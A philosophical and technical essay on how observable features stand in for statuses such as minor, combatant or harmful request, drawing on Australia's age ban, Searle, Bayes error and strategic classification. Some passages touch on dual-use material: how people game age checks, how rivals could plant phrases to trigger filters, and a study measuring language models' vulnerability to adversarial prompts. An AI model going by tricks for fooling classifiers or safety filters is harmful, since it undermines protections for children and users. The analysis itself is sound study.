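# Perceptual proxies for moral and legal status, and how adversaries exploit them

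## Status, its grounds and the features a system can observe

A perceptual proxy is an observable feature, or a score computed from such features, that a person or machine uses in place of a moral or legal status. A status is a standing that changes how others may treat someone or something, such as combatant, minor or prohibited content. Nobody can see a status directly, so soldiers rely on clothing and movement, website age checks use faces, and content filters use the wording of messages. These proxies are often good enough, but people who want a different verdict can exploit them, because it is usually easier to change appearance or wording than the facts that determine the status.

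In December 2025, a law took effect in Australia that bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the large social media platforms. Noah Jones, a 15-year-old from Sydney, said that he frowned slightly at the camera during Snapchat's age check and was classified as over 16. The Washington Times (2025) repeated his account from another newspaper, and his word is the only evidence for it.

Jones's status was that of an "age-restricted user", which under the *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* means an Australian child who has not reached 16. The ground of that status, the fact that gave it to him, was his date of birth. Snapchat observed neither. It had an image of his frowning face, which was the observable feature, and software that estimated an age from the image, and it decided to let him through. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes such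 software as predicting a person's age from a photograph or video frame without trying to establish who the person is, so it never looks up a birth date. By the time ABC News published *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) that November, Jones had turned 16 and the ban no longer applied to him. His status had changed on his birthday, although his face presumably looked much the same as it had the night before.

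### Brute and institutional facts

A better camera can't solve the problem, partly because the same events can create a debt in one context and not in another. In *On Brute Facts* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined ordering potatoes from her grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She argued that her debt consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill, given a society in which people buy and sell. But if the whole procedure was a scene in an amateur film, she owes nothing, even if the grocer lets her eat the potatoes afterwards.

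Anscombe called the order and the delivery "brute" facts relative to the debt because, in the right setting, they make it true that she owes the money. Carting potatoes to a house and leaving them there is, in turn, brute relative to supplying someone with potatoes. Those actions usually amount to supplying them, but not if the grocer has arranged for a stranger to take the potatoes away again. Anscombe denied that anyone could list in advance every circumstance that would upset the usual reading. People ordinarily don't need such a list, because they accept the usual reading unless something gives them a reason to doubt it. She noted that this makes deception always possible.

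The American philosopher John Searle's general theory distinguishes brute facts, such as that a piece of paper exists or that someone occupies a plot of land, from institutional facts, such as that the paper is a twenty-dollar bill or that the occupier owns the land. Institutional facts hold only because people collectively accept that certain things have a certain standing. Searle's formula for this is "X counts as Y in context C". In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), he argued that counting as Y adds a set of rights, duties and permissions. In Jones's case, a child born less than 16 years ago (X) counts as an age-restricted user (Y) under Australian law (C), which gives the platform a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him from having an account.

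In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle describes a dog that can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. The same light reaches the dog and its owner, but only the owner can represent the event as a move in a game. A dog trained to bark whenever a man carries a ball across a line would nearly always bark at the right moment during a match, but it would also bark at practice sessions. A camera wired to a classifier is in roughly this position, since its output is a trained response to patterns in light. A sharper lens would capture more brute facts, but not the institutional fact that the man scored.

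A sentence can be rich in meaning and still be "brute", in Anscombe's relative sense, in relation to the status of the request it makes. Even a text filter can therefore miss that status, although words are wholly institutional and a modern language model handles their meaning well. Searle points out in *Human Social Reality and Language* that a speaker can predict that you will leave the room or order you to leave it. The content is the same in both cases, and only what the speaker is doing with it differs. The filter receives the content, but the characters may contain no trace of that difference.

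Age shows that the institutional character of a status is only one obstacle to observing it. A birth is a brute fact, since it would have happened without any parliament or law, but a camera cannot record a birth that happened fifteen years ago. Australian legislators dealt with the institutional obstacle by writing a rule that assigns a status based on date of birth. No rule gives a date of birth from a face, so the system relies on the statistical tendency of people of about the same age to look alike.

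*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, a 2020 paper on how models represent social categories, distinguishes features that constitute a status from features that are only causally connected with it. In the Northern Hemisphere, August is part of what summer is, not a cause of it. Likewise, being born less than 16 years ago constitutes being under 16. A smooth chin is only an effect of being young, so it can have other causes, and a young person may not have one. The distinction holds well enough for a statutory age limit, but according to the paper it is harder to maintain under scrutiny, especially for social categories, where a cluster of practices and beliefs may constitute the status.

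Jones's result is an error even though everyone concerned accepts that he is 16. This is puzzling if a status exists only because people accept it. The philosopher Barry Smith raised a similar problem for Searle in *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), a published exchange between the two. Smith imagined that he had murdered the owner of a house, hidden her body in the cellar and altered the land register, so that everybody took him for the owner. He would count as the owner without being the owner. Searle replied that calling a banknote counterfeit, or a boundary false, already appeals to criteria for what counts, and that these criteria ought to prevail over what people happen to be doing. Whichever of them has the better theory of property, Parliament made age the criterion in Jones's case, so a scan that passes a 15-year-old is mistaken however many platforms act on it. If the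 law had restricted everyone who *looks* under 16, the ground would have been facial appearance, and there would have been far less for the scan to get wrong.

### Minors, combatants and harmful requests

Of the statuses that machines now have to judge, being a minor has the clearest ground, which is a person's date of birth. That date never changes, it determines years in advance when the status will end, and most countries keep an official record of it. The law can set the age limit at 13, 16 or 18 for different purposes, but each limit depends on the same date. A platform that judges age from faces, online behaviour or the birth date a user types in is therefore estimating a fact that is usually already on record.

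Combatants are harder to identify. The law of armed conflict allows each side to attack members of the other side's armed forces, with exceptions such as medics and chaplains, and to attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Strictly, only the first group are combatants, but a targeting decision has to identify both. A soldier who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, is protected from attack. The ground for the status is therefore a person's role in an organisation together with what they are doing at the time, and it can change within seconds. Armies keep lists of their own members but do not share them with the enemy, who has to rely on clothing, movement, radio signals and what a person appears to be carrying.

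The grounds for calling a request to an AI model harmful are the asker's purpose and the likely effect of an answer. A worried parent or a poisoner might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. No register records the asker's private purpose or an effect that hasn't happened yet. The line between harmful and acceptable requests is also less settled than the lines in the other two cases, because much of it comes from policies that companies write for their own models. Two people who agree on every fact about a request can still disagree about whether the model should answer it, which doesn't happen with a question like whether Jones was 15.

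### From features to a decision

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) sets out the vocabulary of machine learning. Features are the properties that describe an item, such as the words in an email or a patient's clinical measurements. Labels are the classes to which items may belong. A classifier is a function that takes the features and returns a label, and a learning algorithm builds it from many examples. Many classifiers first produce a score, such as an estimated age for a face or a number between 0 and 1 representing the probability that a message breaks a rule.

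A score has no effect until the deployer, the party that runs the system, acts on it. To do so, the deployer has to choose a threshold, the score at which treatment changes. One Australian mother told a broadcaster, in a report that The Washington Times repeated, that an age check judged her 12-year-old daughter to be 14 or over without make-up and 17 or over with make-up and false lashes. With a threshold of 16, only the higher estimate would have got her an account.

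An item is *wrongly included* when the system treats it as having a status it lacks, and *wrongly excluded* when the system treats it as lacking a status it has. Jones was wrongly excluded from the under-16s. A 17-year-old in a 2025 Australian trial of age-checking tools was wrongly included when one tool took her for 13 (RNZ, 2025). The usual term "false positive" can mislead here because its meaning depends on what the system is designed to detect. A child taken for an adult is a false positive if the system detects adults, but a false negative if it detects children.

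| Status | Ground | What a system can observe | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (under 16) | Date of birth | Face, online behaviour, a typed-in birth date | A 17-year-old loses an account | A 15-year-old keeps one |
| Combatant | Role and present conduct | Clothing, movement, signals, objects in hand | Soldiers attack a civilian | A fighter passes for a civilian |
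| Harmful request | Purpose and likely effect | Wording, earlier messages | A model turns a worried parent away | A model helps a poisoner |

For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a platform with a minimum age of 16 requires an estimated age of 18 instead of 16, it admits fewer 15-year-olds but rejects more 16-year-olds. Only better features, or a better way of interpreting them, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

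Where the threshold should sit depends on how bad each error is, and a little algebra makes this exact. Suppose that the score is a probability *p* that the item has the status, and that it is accurate in the sense that of all items scored 0.7, seven in ten really have it. Let *a* be the harm of wrongly including an item and *b* the harm of wrongly excluding one. Treating the item as having the status carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*. Treating it as lacking the status carries an expected harm of *pb*. The first is smaller than the second whenever

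*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a company thinks answering a harmful request is ten times worse than refusing a harmless one, then *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, and its model should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The model will then turn away many innocent people, which is correct by the company's own valuation. If a commander thinks killing a civilian is nine times worse than letting a fighter go, the threshold for attacking is a 0.9 probability that the target is a fighter. Both ratios are invented, and the law of war does not leave this weighting to a commander's personal valuation. The values of *a* and *b* are moral judgements that the training data does not settle, and whoever sets the threshold makes them, knowingly or not.

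The same proxy can therefore call for different thresholds in different places. The British government plans to use facial age estimation from 2027 to help determine the ages of asylum seekers at the border, according to Ars Technica's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers' faces for age checks* (2026). If Snapchat fails to recognise a 15-year-old as a child, he gains an account that the law meant to keep from him. The same error at the border may deny him the protections that the asylum system gives to children. People also have an incentive to look older on Snapchat but younger at the border.

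### Who may want the wrong answer

The errors described so far could all be accidents, but many errors are caused deliberately, most obviously by the classified party, the person whose status the system judges. *Australia banned under-16s from social media* (Swan and Gossling, 2026) describes a 14-year-old from the Gold Coast who lost his Snapchat account under the ban and got it back within seconds by having his mother scan her face. The software may have judged the mother's age correctly, but the face was not the account holder's. *Snapchat touts safety as under-16 age-check loopholes emerge* (Mediaweek, 2026) reports that Snapchat's check does not compare the face with the age or gender on the account. The boy's mother also helped him willingly, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on adults' cooperation.

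The adversary can also be a rival who wants the system to misjudge a third party. An army that might gain from its enemy bombing civilians could try to make those civilians look like fighters. Someone with a grudge might plant a forbidden phrase in another person's page so that a filter takes the page down. The victim is the party being classified, who may not know about the manipulation until the decision arrives. Behaving honestly does not protect the victim, because the rival can alter the features the system observes without changing the victim's behaviour.

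The deployer chooses the proxy and may prefer a convenient one. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line* reports a test of the ten platforms under the Australian ban. None let users sign up if they declared an age under 16, but only the livestreaming site Kick refused an account to a user without proof of age. A typed-in birth date has the same form as the ground of the status but is very easy to fake. When Instagram banned Jones, he opened a new account with a different date of birth, and "that was all it took", he told Mediaweek for *Banned, then back online*.

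Weak age checks are not always a sign of bad faith. Snapchat does not match faces with accounts because of privacy safeguards, which many of its users would want. But a platform earns nothing from the children it turns away, so its interests here are closer to those of the 15-year-old at the camera than to the regulator's. A fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for failing to take reasonable steps counters that incentive, though its effect depends largely on how demanding a check the regulator and the courts consider reasonable.

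## Why the same appearance can carry different statuses

Better software cannot remove every mistake about a status, because two people can look exactly alike to a sensor and still differ in how others may treat them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The status of a person or thing depends on its ground, whatever its appearance.
2. Two cases can give a sensor the same input even though their grounds give them different statuses.
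3. A classifier gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same input.
4. Whatever verdict it gives on that input, it is therefore wrong about one of the two cases.

Suppose two men in their thirties are each walking along a field track at dusk with a rifle over one shoulder. One is a farmer who shoots foxes. The other belongs to an armed group and is on his way to an ambush, so his enemies may lawfully attack him but not the farmer. A drone far overhead could record the same few seconds of video in both cases. Software that labels this video either "fighter" or "civilian" will be wrong about one of the men.

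Few philosophers would dispute that the two men's statuses differ because of some further fact about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), people on both sides of the debate about whether moral properties are natural ones typically accept "supervenience", the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. Legal statuses under any one law plausibly work the same way. The difference between the farmer and the fighter is therefore real, but it lies in the fighter's membership and plans, which the camera doesn't capture. The argument fails where the input already contains the fact that determines the status. For example, if a forum bans a certain word no matter why anyone uses it, the text contains all the information a filter needs.

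Randomizing its verdicts doesn't make a system more accurate. Suppose that of every 100 men who would produce this video, 90 are farmers and 10 are fighters. Software that always answers "farmer" is wrong 10 times. If it answers "fighter" at random with probability *q*, it misclassifies an average of 90*q* farmers and 10(1 − *q*) fighters, a total of 10 + 80*q*, which is lowest when *q* is zero. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing schoolchildren's misconceptions in algebra, gives the general result that no classifier's probability of error on a given input can be below 1 − π<sub>max</sub>, where π<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely explanation of that input. The problem arises in algebra because different rules can produce the same answer. For example, a pupil who thinks that squaring a number means doubling it still gets 2² right.

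The Bayes error is this minimum averaged over all the inputs a system receives. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, proved that it is above zero exactly when the same input can occur with different labels. They illustrate this with a photograph that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog.

No two high-resolution videos match pixel for pixel, but a difference of a few pixels helps identify a fighter only if it is related to being one, and the shadow of a passing cloud isn't. The problem therefore arises with real cameras whenever a video could have come from either man. More videos become ambiguous in this way if the deployer wants a system whose verdicts don't change when the video is slightly altered. Zhang and Sun studied classifiers that must provably give the right label to an image and to every slightly altered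 version of it. They calculated that no classifier could do this for more than 67.49 percent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The best existing method had reached 62.84 percent by 2023.

### More sensors, human judges and excusable mistakes

Better equipment can reduce the drone's errors, but it doesn't always. Suppose the drone gets a radio detector, and 8 of the 10 fighters carry handsets, as do 4 of the 90 farmers. The most accurate policy is now to label the 12 men with handsets as fighters and everyone else as farmers. This mislabels 4 farmers and 2 fighters, or 6 men instead of 10. Each man with a handset still has only a two-thirds chance of being a fighter, so a commander who required a 90 percent chance would attack none of them. If 9 farmers carried handsets, the detector would not reduce the number of errors, because most of the men with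 handsets would be farmers, even though a fighter would be eight times as likely as a farmer to have one.

Zhang and Sun treat any extra data as part of the problem that the classifier has to solve, so adding a sensor in effect creates a new problem with its own minimum error. The new minimum can't be higher than the old one, since a classifier can ignore the extra data, but it is zero only if a farmer and a fighter never produce identical inputs, even with the new data included. Part of the difference between them may be a plan that the fighter has told nobody. A deployer will also rarely know the minimum. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that calculating it exactly requires the true probabilities, which people seldom have, and that designers may therefore search for an accuracy that no classifier could reach.

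*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. One reason it gives is that categories like valid target require value judgements about concrete circumstances. If so, more measurements might not remove the need for that judgement.

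The limit applies to people too. A soldier who watches the same video has the same minimum error as the software, because the minimum depends on the information available, not on who or what processes it. A soldier on the track could call out to the man or follow him home, but that would provide a different input. Defenders of autonomous weapons add that soldiers are often frightened, tired or biased, and so may make far more mistakes than the minimum. They may be right. The identical-input argument gives no reason to prefer a human over a machine with the same information, though it does give a reason to prefer whichever can find out more before acting.

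Lawyers may object that an unavoidable error is not necessarily unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule they cite, which forbids armies to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. An army could obey both prohibitions and still kill the farmer through an honest mistake. Similarly, Snapchat may have taken the "reasonable steps" that Australian law requires and still have been wrong about Noah Jones.

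I think this objection is correct about blame, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the farmer is still not a fighter even if whoever kills him has an excuse.

It also suits a single mistake, such as a soldier shooting one farmer in error, better than a policy. A deployer that knows 4 of every 12 men its system selects will be farmers has accepted those deaths in advance, so it can't call them accidents.

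### Whether moral categories have a pattern

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could learn a moral category even if it had every non-moral fact about a situation, including what people intended. They argue that the category may be "shapeless", meaning that the things in it have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using moral concepts. The idea goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell. He pointed out that supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ morally if they are otherwise identical, doesn't guarantee any non-moral resemblance among all the cases that share a moral label.

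Cruelty is a standard example. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's list of cruel acts, which includes kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap hurts more than some of these but is not cruel. The paper also includes Simon Kirchin's example of an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing might be kinder after all. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and the reversals have no obvious stopping point.

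Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They accept that new facts can reverse a verdict. Breaking a promise may seem wrong, then right once we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again once we learn that it led to many more deaths. But people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be inexplicable unless the examples shared a pattern that learners pick up. The pattern could be very complicated, and could take the form "has feature A, or B, or C".

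Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several explanations of how people know when a word applies. One is that the cases share a pattern too complicated for anyone to state, but its defenders must then explain how children learn it. People may instead learn typical cases and judge others by their resemblance to these, which would explain why they identify a robin as a bird more quickly than they do a penguin. Or they may share a way of life that makes certain acts seem alike. In Tsu's example, an elderly man dances in colourful clothes before his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common and still not understand why the dances showed filial piety.

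Machine learning has weakened the objection about learnability. Image classifiers use examples to learn patterns that no engineer can write down, so a finite learner can evidently do this. Väyrynen's own argument supports this conclusion. He suggests that shapelessness, if it exists, is not special to morality, since nobody can define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either. Software recognises horses well enough without such a definition.

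If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a classifier could in principle learn cruelty from enough varied examples. But their pattern runs through all the facts of a case, including motives and consequences, so a camera that records only some of those facts could still receive identical inputs from a cruel act and a kind one. If moral categories are shapeless, a classifier that receives only neutral descriptions may do well on cases like its training examples, but it shouldn't be expected to handle new kinds of case. Roberts defends a view of this sort in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), and Väyrynen quotes her claim that an outsider could not learn to copy a community's use of a moral word without engaging with the community's values. A language model is an unusual outsider because its training text is full of people calling things cruel and arguing about it, so shapelessness, even if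 true, is less of a problem for a language model than for a camera. If people judge by typical cases, a classifier that copies their judgments should be least reliable at the edges of a category, which is where an adversary would want to operate.

Evidence from inside language models is mixed. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared the internal representations of 23 models with human moral judgements. In 18 of the models, typical examples of care and typical examples of harm lay in similar directions instead of opposite ones. The researchers then trained four models to prefer the answers that people had given. The models judged moral questions more accurately and became more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, but their internal categories barely changed. Training the categories directly made the three Qwen3 models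 less vulnerable. In the smallest, it cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from about 26 to 15 percent. Training on shuffled labels produced about a fifth of that reduction, so not all of it came from the moral content.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) is more encouraging. It found related but distinct internal directions for six kinds of moral concern, although their arrangement reflected the statistics of the training text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that recovered such concerns from models' middle layers, as well as studies that found the representations brittle. This evidence gives a practical reason to distrust good answers on familiar cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts the name "facsimile problem" for the worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral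 reasoning without having stable commitments. The evidence doesn't settle whether morality has a pattern, since a model could fail to learn one that exists.

### Categories that apply "unless"

Even a category with a learnable pattern may have exceptions that nobody can list in full. In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such concepts "defeasible". A student may learn that a contract requires two parties, an offer, and an acceptance. Hart argued that the student must still learn what can follow the word "unless", because the contract may fail if one party deceived or threatened the other, or was insane at the time. He doubted that a single positive condition, such as genuine consent, could replace the varied list of defences. Hart later gave up the paper's main thesis, about what people do when they say that someone performed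 an action, but legal theorists still use his account of defeasibility.

The same is true of "combatant" when deciding whom to attack. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target unless he is a medic or hors de combat, among other exceptions. A classifier can detect the uniform and learn common signs of an exception, such as raised hands, from labelled examples. But an image that shows no exception is evidence that none exists only if the exception would have been visible. An exception that nobody thought of will also be missing from the training data, so the classifier will wrongly label the soldier a lawful target.

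Courts manage defeasible concepts partly through procedure. A judge can presume that a contract is valid and leave the defendant to plead duress. An automated system that acts immediately on a presumption removes the chance to raise an exception. A platform can restore that chance by letting users appeal account closures, but someone targeted by a missile cannot appeal.

### When the legal category is itself a proxy

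The law's category has so far served as the standard of correctness, but legislators use proxies too. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer discussed a restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb diners. The ban is too broad, since it keeps out quiet dogs, and too narrow, since it does nothing about other disturbances. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he considered whether airlines should make every pilot retire at 60 even though most pilots of that age have excellent eyesight. Any general rule will produce some results that don't serve its purpose.

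Age limits for children are rules of this kind. They are usually meant to protect people who lack the maturity to handle some risk, and they use age as a proxy for maturity because no agency could examine every teenager's judgement. Even Jones's date of birth is therefore a proxy for whatever made legislators worry about 15-year-olds. An age check adds a second proxy by using a face to judge age.

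Errors can build up along such a chain. Suppose that an age limit sorts 80 percent of teenagers correctly by maturity, that a face scan sorts 80 percent correctly by age, and that the errors are independent. The scan will then sort 68 percent correctly by maturity. Both steps are right for 64 percent, and both are wrong for another 4 percent, where the errors cancel out. A mature 15-year-old who gets past the scan is in this last group, because he is under the age limit but has the maturity it is meant to ensure. Tests of age-checking software compare its answers with real ages, so they don't measure errors in the age limit itself.

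Estimating a teenager's maturity directly, perhaps from how they write online, could be worse than estimating their age first. Schauer's defence of rules suggests why, since rules make decisions predictable and limit the discretion of the people who apply them. A teenager whom a platform wrongly takes for 13 can produce a birth certificate, but no document would show that a low maturity score was mistaken.

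In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the inhabitants of the planet Solaria turn a proxy for being human into the definition by instructing their robots that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human. The First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, but Solaria's robots can attack visitors from other worlds without breaking the law as they understand it. The robots are working as instructed, so making them more obedient or giving them sharper hearing would not protect the visitors.

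On an isolated Solaria, the accent would have been an excellent proxy for being human, because every human a robot met would have had it. It fails as soon as people who grew up elsewhere arrive. In the novel, the Solarians chose the accent because it excluded outsiders, but a designer who tested robots only on Solarians could choose it without meaning to exclude anyone and see no errors. Robots that relied on the accent would also protect any visitor who could imitate it.

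## What happens to a proxy when people adapt to it

A proxy that sorts people well in testing may stop doing so once people know what it is used to decide. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the school could count each family's books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who hear about the count can raise it by buying books that nobody reads.

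Filling the attic is gaming, which means responding to a system's classification rule by changing the features it observes but not the ground of the status. The school could also make mistakes without any gaming. A gifted child may happen to live in a flat with no shelves, which is a random error. Families may switch to e-books for convenience, so the count falls everywhere and predicts less than it did. Machine-learning researchers call this "concept drift", and it can happen even if no family has heard of the school's rule. Other parents may respond to the rule by buying books and reading them to their child every night. If the child becomes a better pupil as a result, the ground has changed along with the feature, and the school is right to admit her.

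Retraining on fresh data works well against drift but less well against gaming, because people can adapt to the new rule too. If a school retrained its software after families had filled their attics with books to game it, the software would learn to ignore books, and the school would lose a proxy that had once been informative.

### Mimicry, concealment and other ways to get the wrong verdict

Mimicry is gaming that displays the features of a status one doesn't have, as when someone who has never served wears a soldier's uniform. Concealment is gaming that hides the features of a status one does have, as when a fighter takes off his uniform and keeps fighting. When there are only two verdicts, a single act often does both. Noah Jones's frown hid the signs that he was 15 and imitated the signs of being older. Armies can do either with adversarial inputs, such as a painted pattern that makes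 software misread a vehicle.

People sometimes change their features to get the verdict they deserve. The 17-year-old whom an age check took for 13 could put on make-up and try again. This would change her appearance but not her age, so it is gaming in the sense used here, even though the new verdict would be correct. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use "gaming" more narrowly, for behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted outcome. They count correcting a system's mistakes as a benefit of telling people how it works.

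Someone can also get a wrong verdict without a disguise by trying repeatedly. Suppose a check that anyone can repeat, such as a face scan, wrongly passes a child on 5 percent of tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 40 percent after ten tries and 64 percent after twenty. Real tries are not independent, since software that judges a face correctly once will probably do so again, so the true figures should be lower. Still, a deployer who measures the error rate only on single tries learns little about how often children who keep trying will pass.

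An adversary can also get someone else misclassified. For example, a person with a grudge might plant a forbidden phrase in another person's page. Harsher penalties discourage people from using the phrase themselves, but they also make this attack more rewarding.

### The price of a pass

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game in which the deployer moves first, publishing a rule *f* that gives a verdict on any set of features *x*. A person with features *x* can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). She chooses the *x*′ that maximises *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′), so she changes her features only when the better verdict is worth more to her than the cost. The deployer anticipates this and looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

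Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and everyone who would honestly score 60 or more deserves to pass. Passing is worth 1, and candidates can use tricks to gain extra points, losing 0.1 per point. Someone who would honestly score 50 loses exactly 1 by reaching the mark, so she breaks even. I assume that she uses the tricks, following *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Everyone who would honestly score 50 or more therefore passes.

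The examiner can respond by raising the pass mark to 70. Candidates are still willing to use tricks to gain up to ten points, so only those who would score 60 or more without tricks pass, which restores the old division. But a deserving candidate with 65 must now spend 0.5 on tricks, and one with exactly 60 must spend 1, the full value she places on passing.

Milli and colleagues define "social burden" as the average cost to deserving people of reaching the pass mark. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the burden is zero with a mark of 60 and 0.125 with a mark of 70. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, improving a deployer's accuracy against gaming always increases this burden. The burden can also be unequal. If each extra point costs some deserving candidates 0.2, perhaps because they can't afford a tutor who knows the tricks, they can raise their scores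 by only five points, and those with honest scores below 65 will miss the mark of 70.

The examiner's remedy stops working if tricks are easier for the people it is meant to stop. Suppose each extra point takes the undeserving only 0.05 units of effort, while it still takes the deserving 0.1. The undeserving can now raise their scores by twenty points, so with a mark of 70, those who start at 50 or above pass again. Raising the mark further keeps them out, but it also shuts out deserving candidates, who can raise their scores by only ten points. The results for 100 candidates spread evenly over the scale are as follows.

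| Pass mark | Undeserving who pass | Deserving who fail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Every pass mark produces at least ten errors. To see why, let *u* be the effort the undeserving need to gain a point, and *d* the effort the deserving need. If a pass is worth 1 unit of effort, the undeserving will add up to 1/*u* points and the deserving up to 1/*d*. The mark must be at least 60 + 1/*u* to keep out all the undeserving, and at most 60 + 1/*d* to let in all the deserving. Both are possible only if gaining a point takes the undeserving at least as much effort as it takes the deserving (*u* ≥ *d*).

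Hardt and colleagues showed that a deployer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of *x*′ minus the cost of *x*, or zero if that is negative. Books fit this description because going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. The deployer can then rank everyone on a single cost scale and shift the threshold, much as the examiner did. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

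*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make any change free in at least one direction. If two people speak with different accents, for example, one of them would have to be able to pick up the other's accent without effort. Hardt and colleagues did test their method under less ideal conditions, using data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulating how spammers would respond. Their method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong and there was only a little gaming.

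### Signalling and Goodhart's law

The exam shows that a proxy stops only people for whom faking it is more trouble than the reward is worth, which may not include a candidate one point short of the mark. The American economist Michael Spence reached a similar condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he asked why employers might pay graduates more even if education taught them nothing useful. In his main example, able workers produce output worth 2 and others produce output worth 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1.

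If employers require 1.5 units, the credential costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5. Since the gain is 1 for both, only the able worker gets it. The credential then identifies able workers perfectly, although earning it taught them nothing. Everyone would get it if employers required less than 1 unit, and nobody would if they required more than 2. Like the deserving candidates in the exam, able workers bear a cost only to prove an ability they already had.

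Many perceptual proxies fail Spence's condition badly. A 15-year-old can frown as easily as an adult, and a fighter can wear a civilian jacket as easily as a farmer. Such proxies can still work while the reward for faking them is small, because few people bother. If a new law or policy makes the verdict more valuable, a proxy can fail without any change to the software or the people it classifies. A trial on volunteers who gain nothing by fooling the system tests the proxy before people have a reason to fake it.

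Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of the problem. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Milli and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's more popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong. The exam was still a good measure after the examiner raised the mark to 70, although the change hurt some deserving candidates. Strathern's version also leaves out how hard it is to adapt to a measure and how much people gain by doing so, which determine how much less reliable the measure becomes.

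### Features that cause the outcome

In the exam example, buying points never makes a candidate more deserving. Most early work made the same assumption, but several recent papers relax it, including *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026). Adaptation may be welcome if the easiest way to change a feature is to improve the quality the deployer cares about.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may help cause repayment, while education may merely be correlated with it, because a comfortable family background makes both education and repayment more likely. An applicant who earns more to qualify becomes a safer borrower, but one who takes a course to qualify may be no more likely to repay than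 before.

Under certain conditions, a rule based only on causal features provably makes no errors once people have adapted. Suppose that nobody with an income below 20,000 repays, that everybody with at least 40,000 does, and that in between it depends on family circumstances the bank can't see. A bank that lends only to people with at least 40,000 will at first reject some who would have repaid. But if everyone in the uncertain range can raise their income to 40,000 and thinks the loan is worth the effort, they will do so and then repay. The result still holds if some people are willing to make an even greater effort, because everyone who reaches 40,000 repays.

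The theorem assumes that the uncertain range has an upper end within reach. Without that assumption, Góis and colleagues found a more modest advantage. A bank that trains the best possible causal rule on past data can cap its average loss after people adapt, although it gives up any information that education would have provided. If it also uses education, it has no such cap, because adaptation can completely break the old correlation. The experiments used mostly synthetic data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real applicants behave this way.

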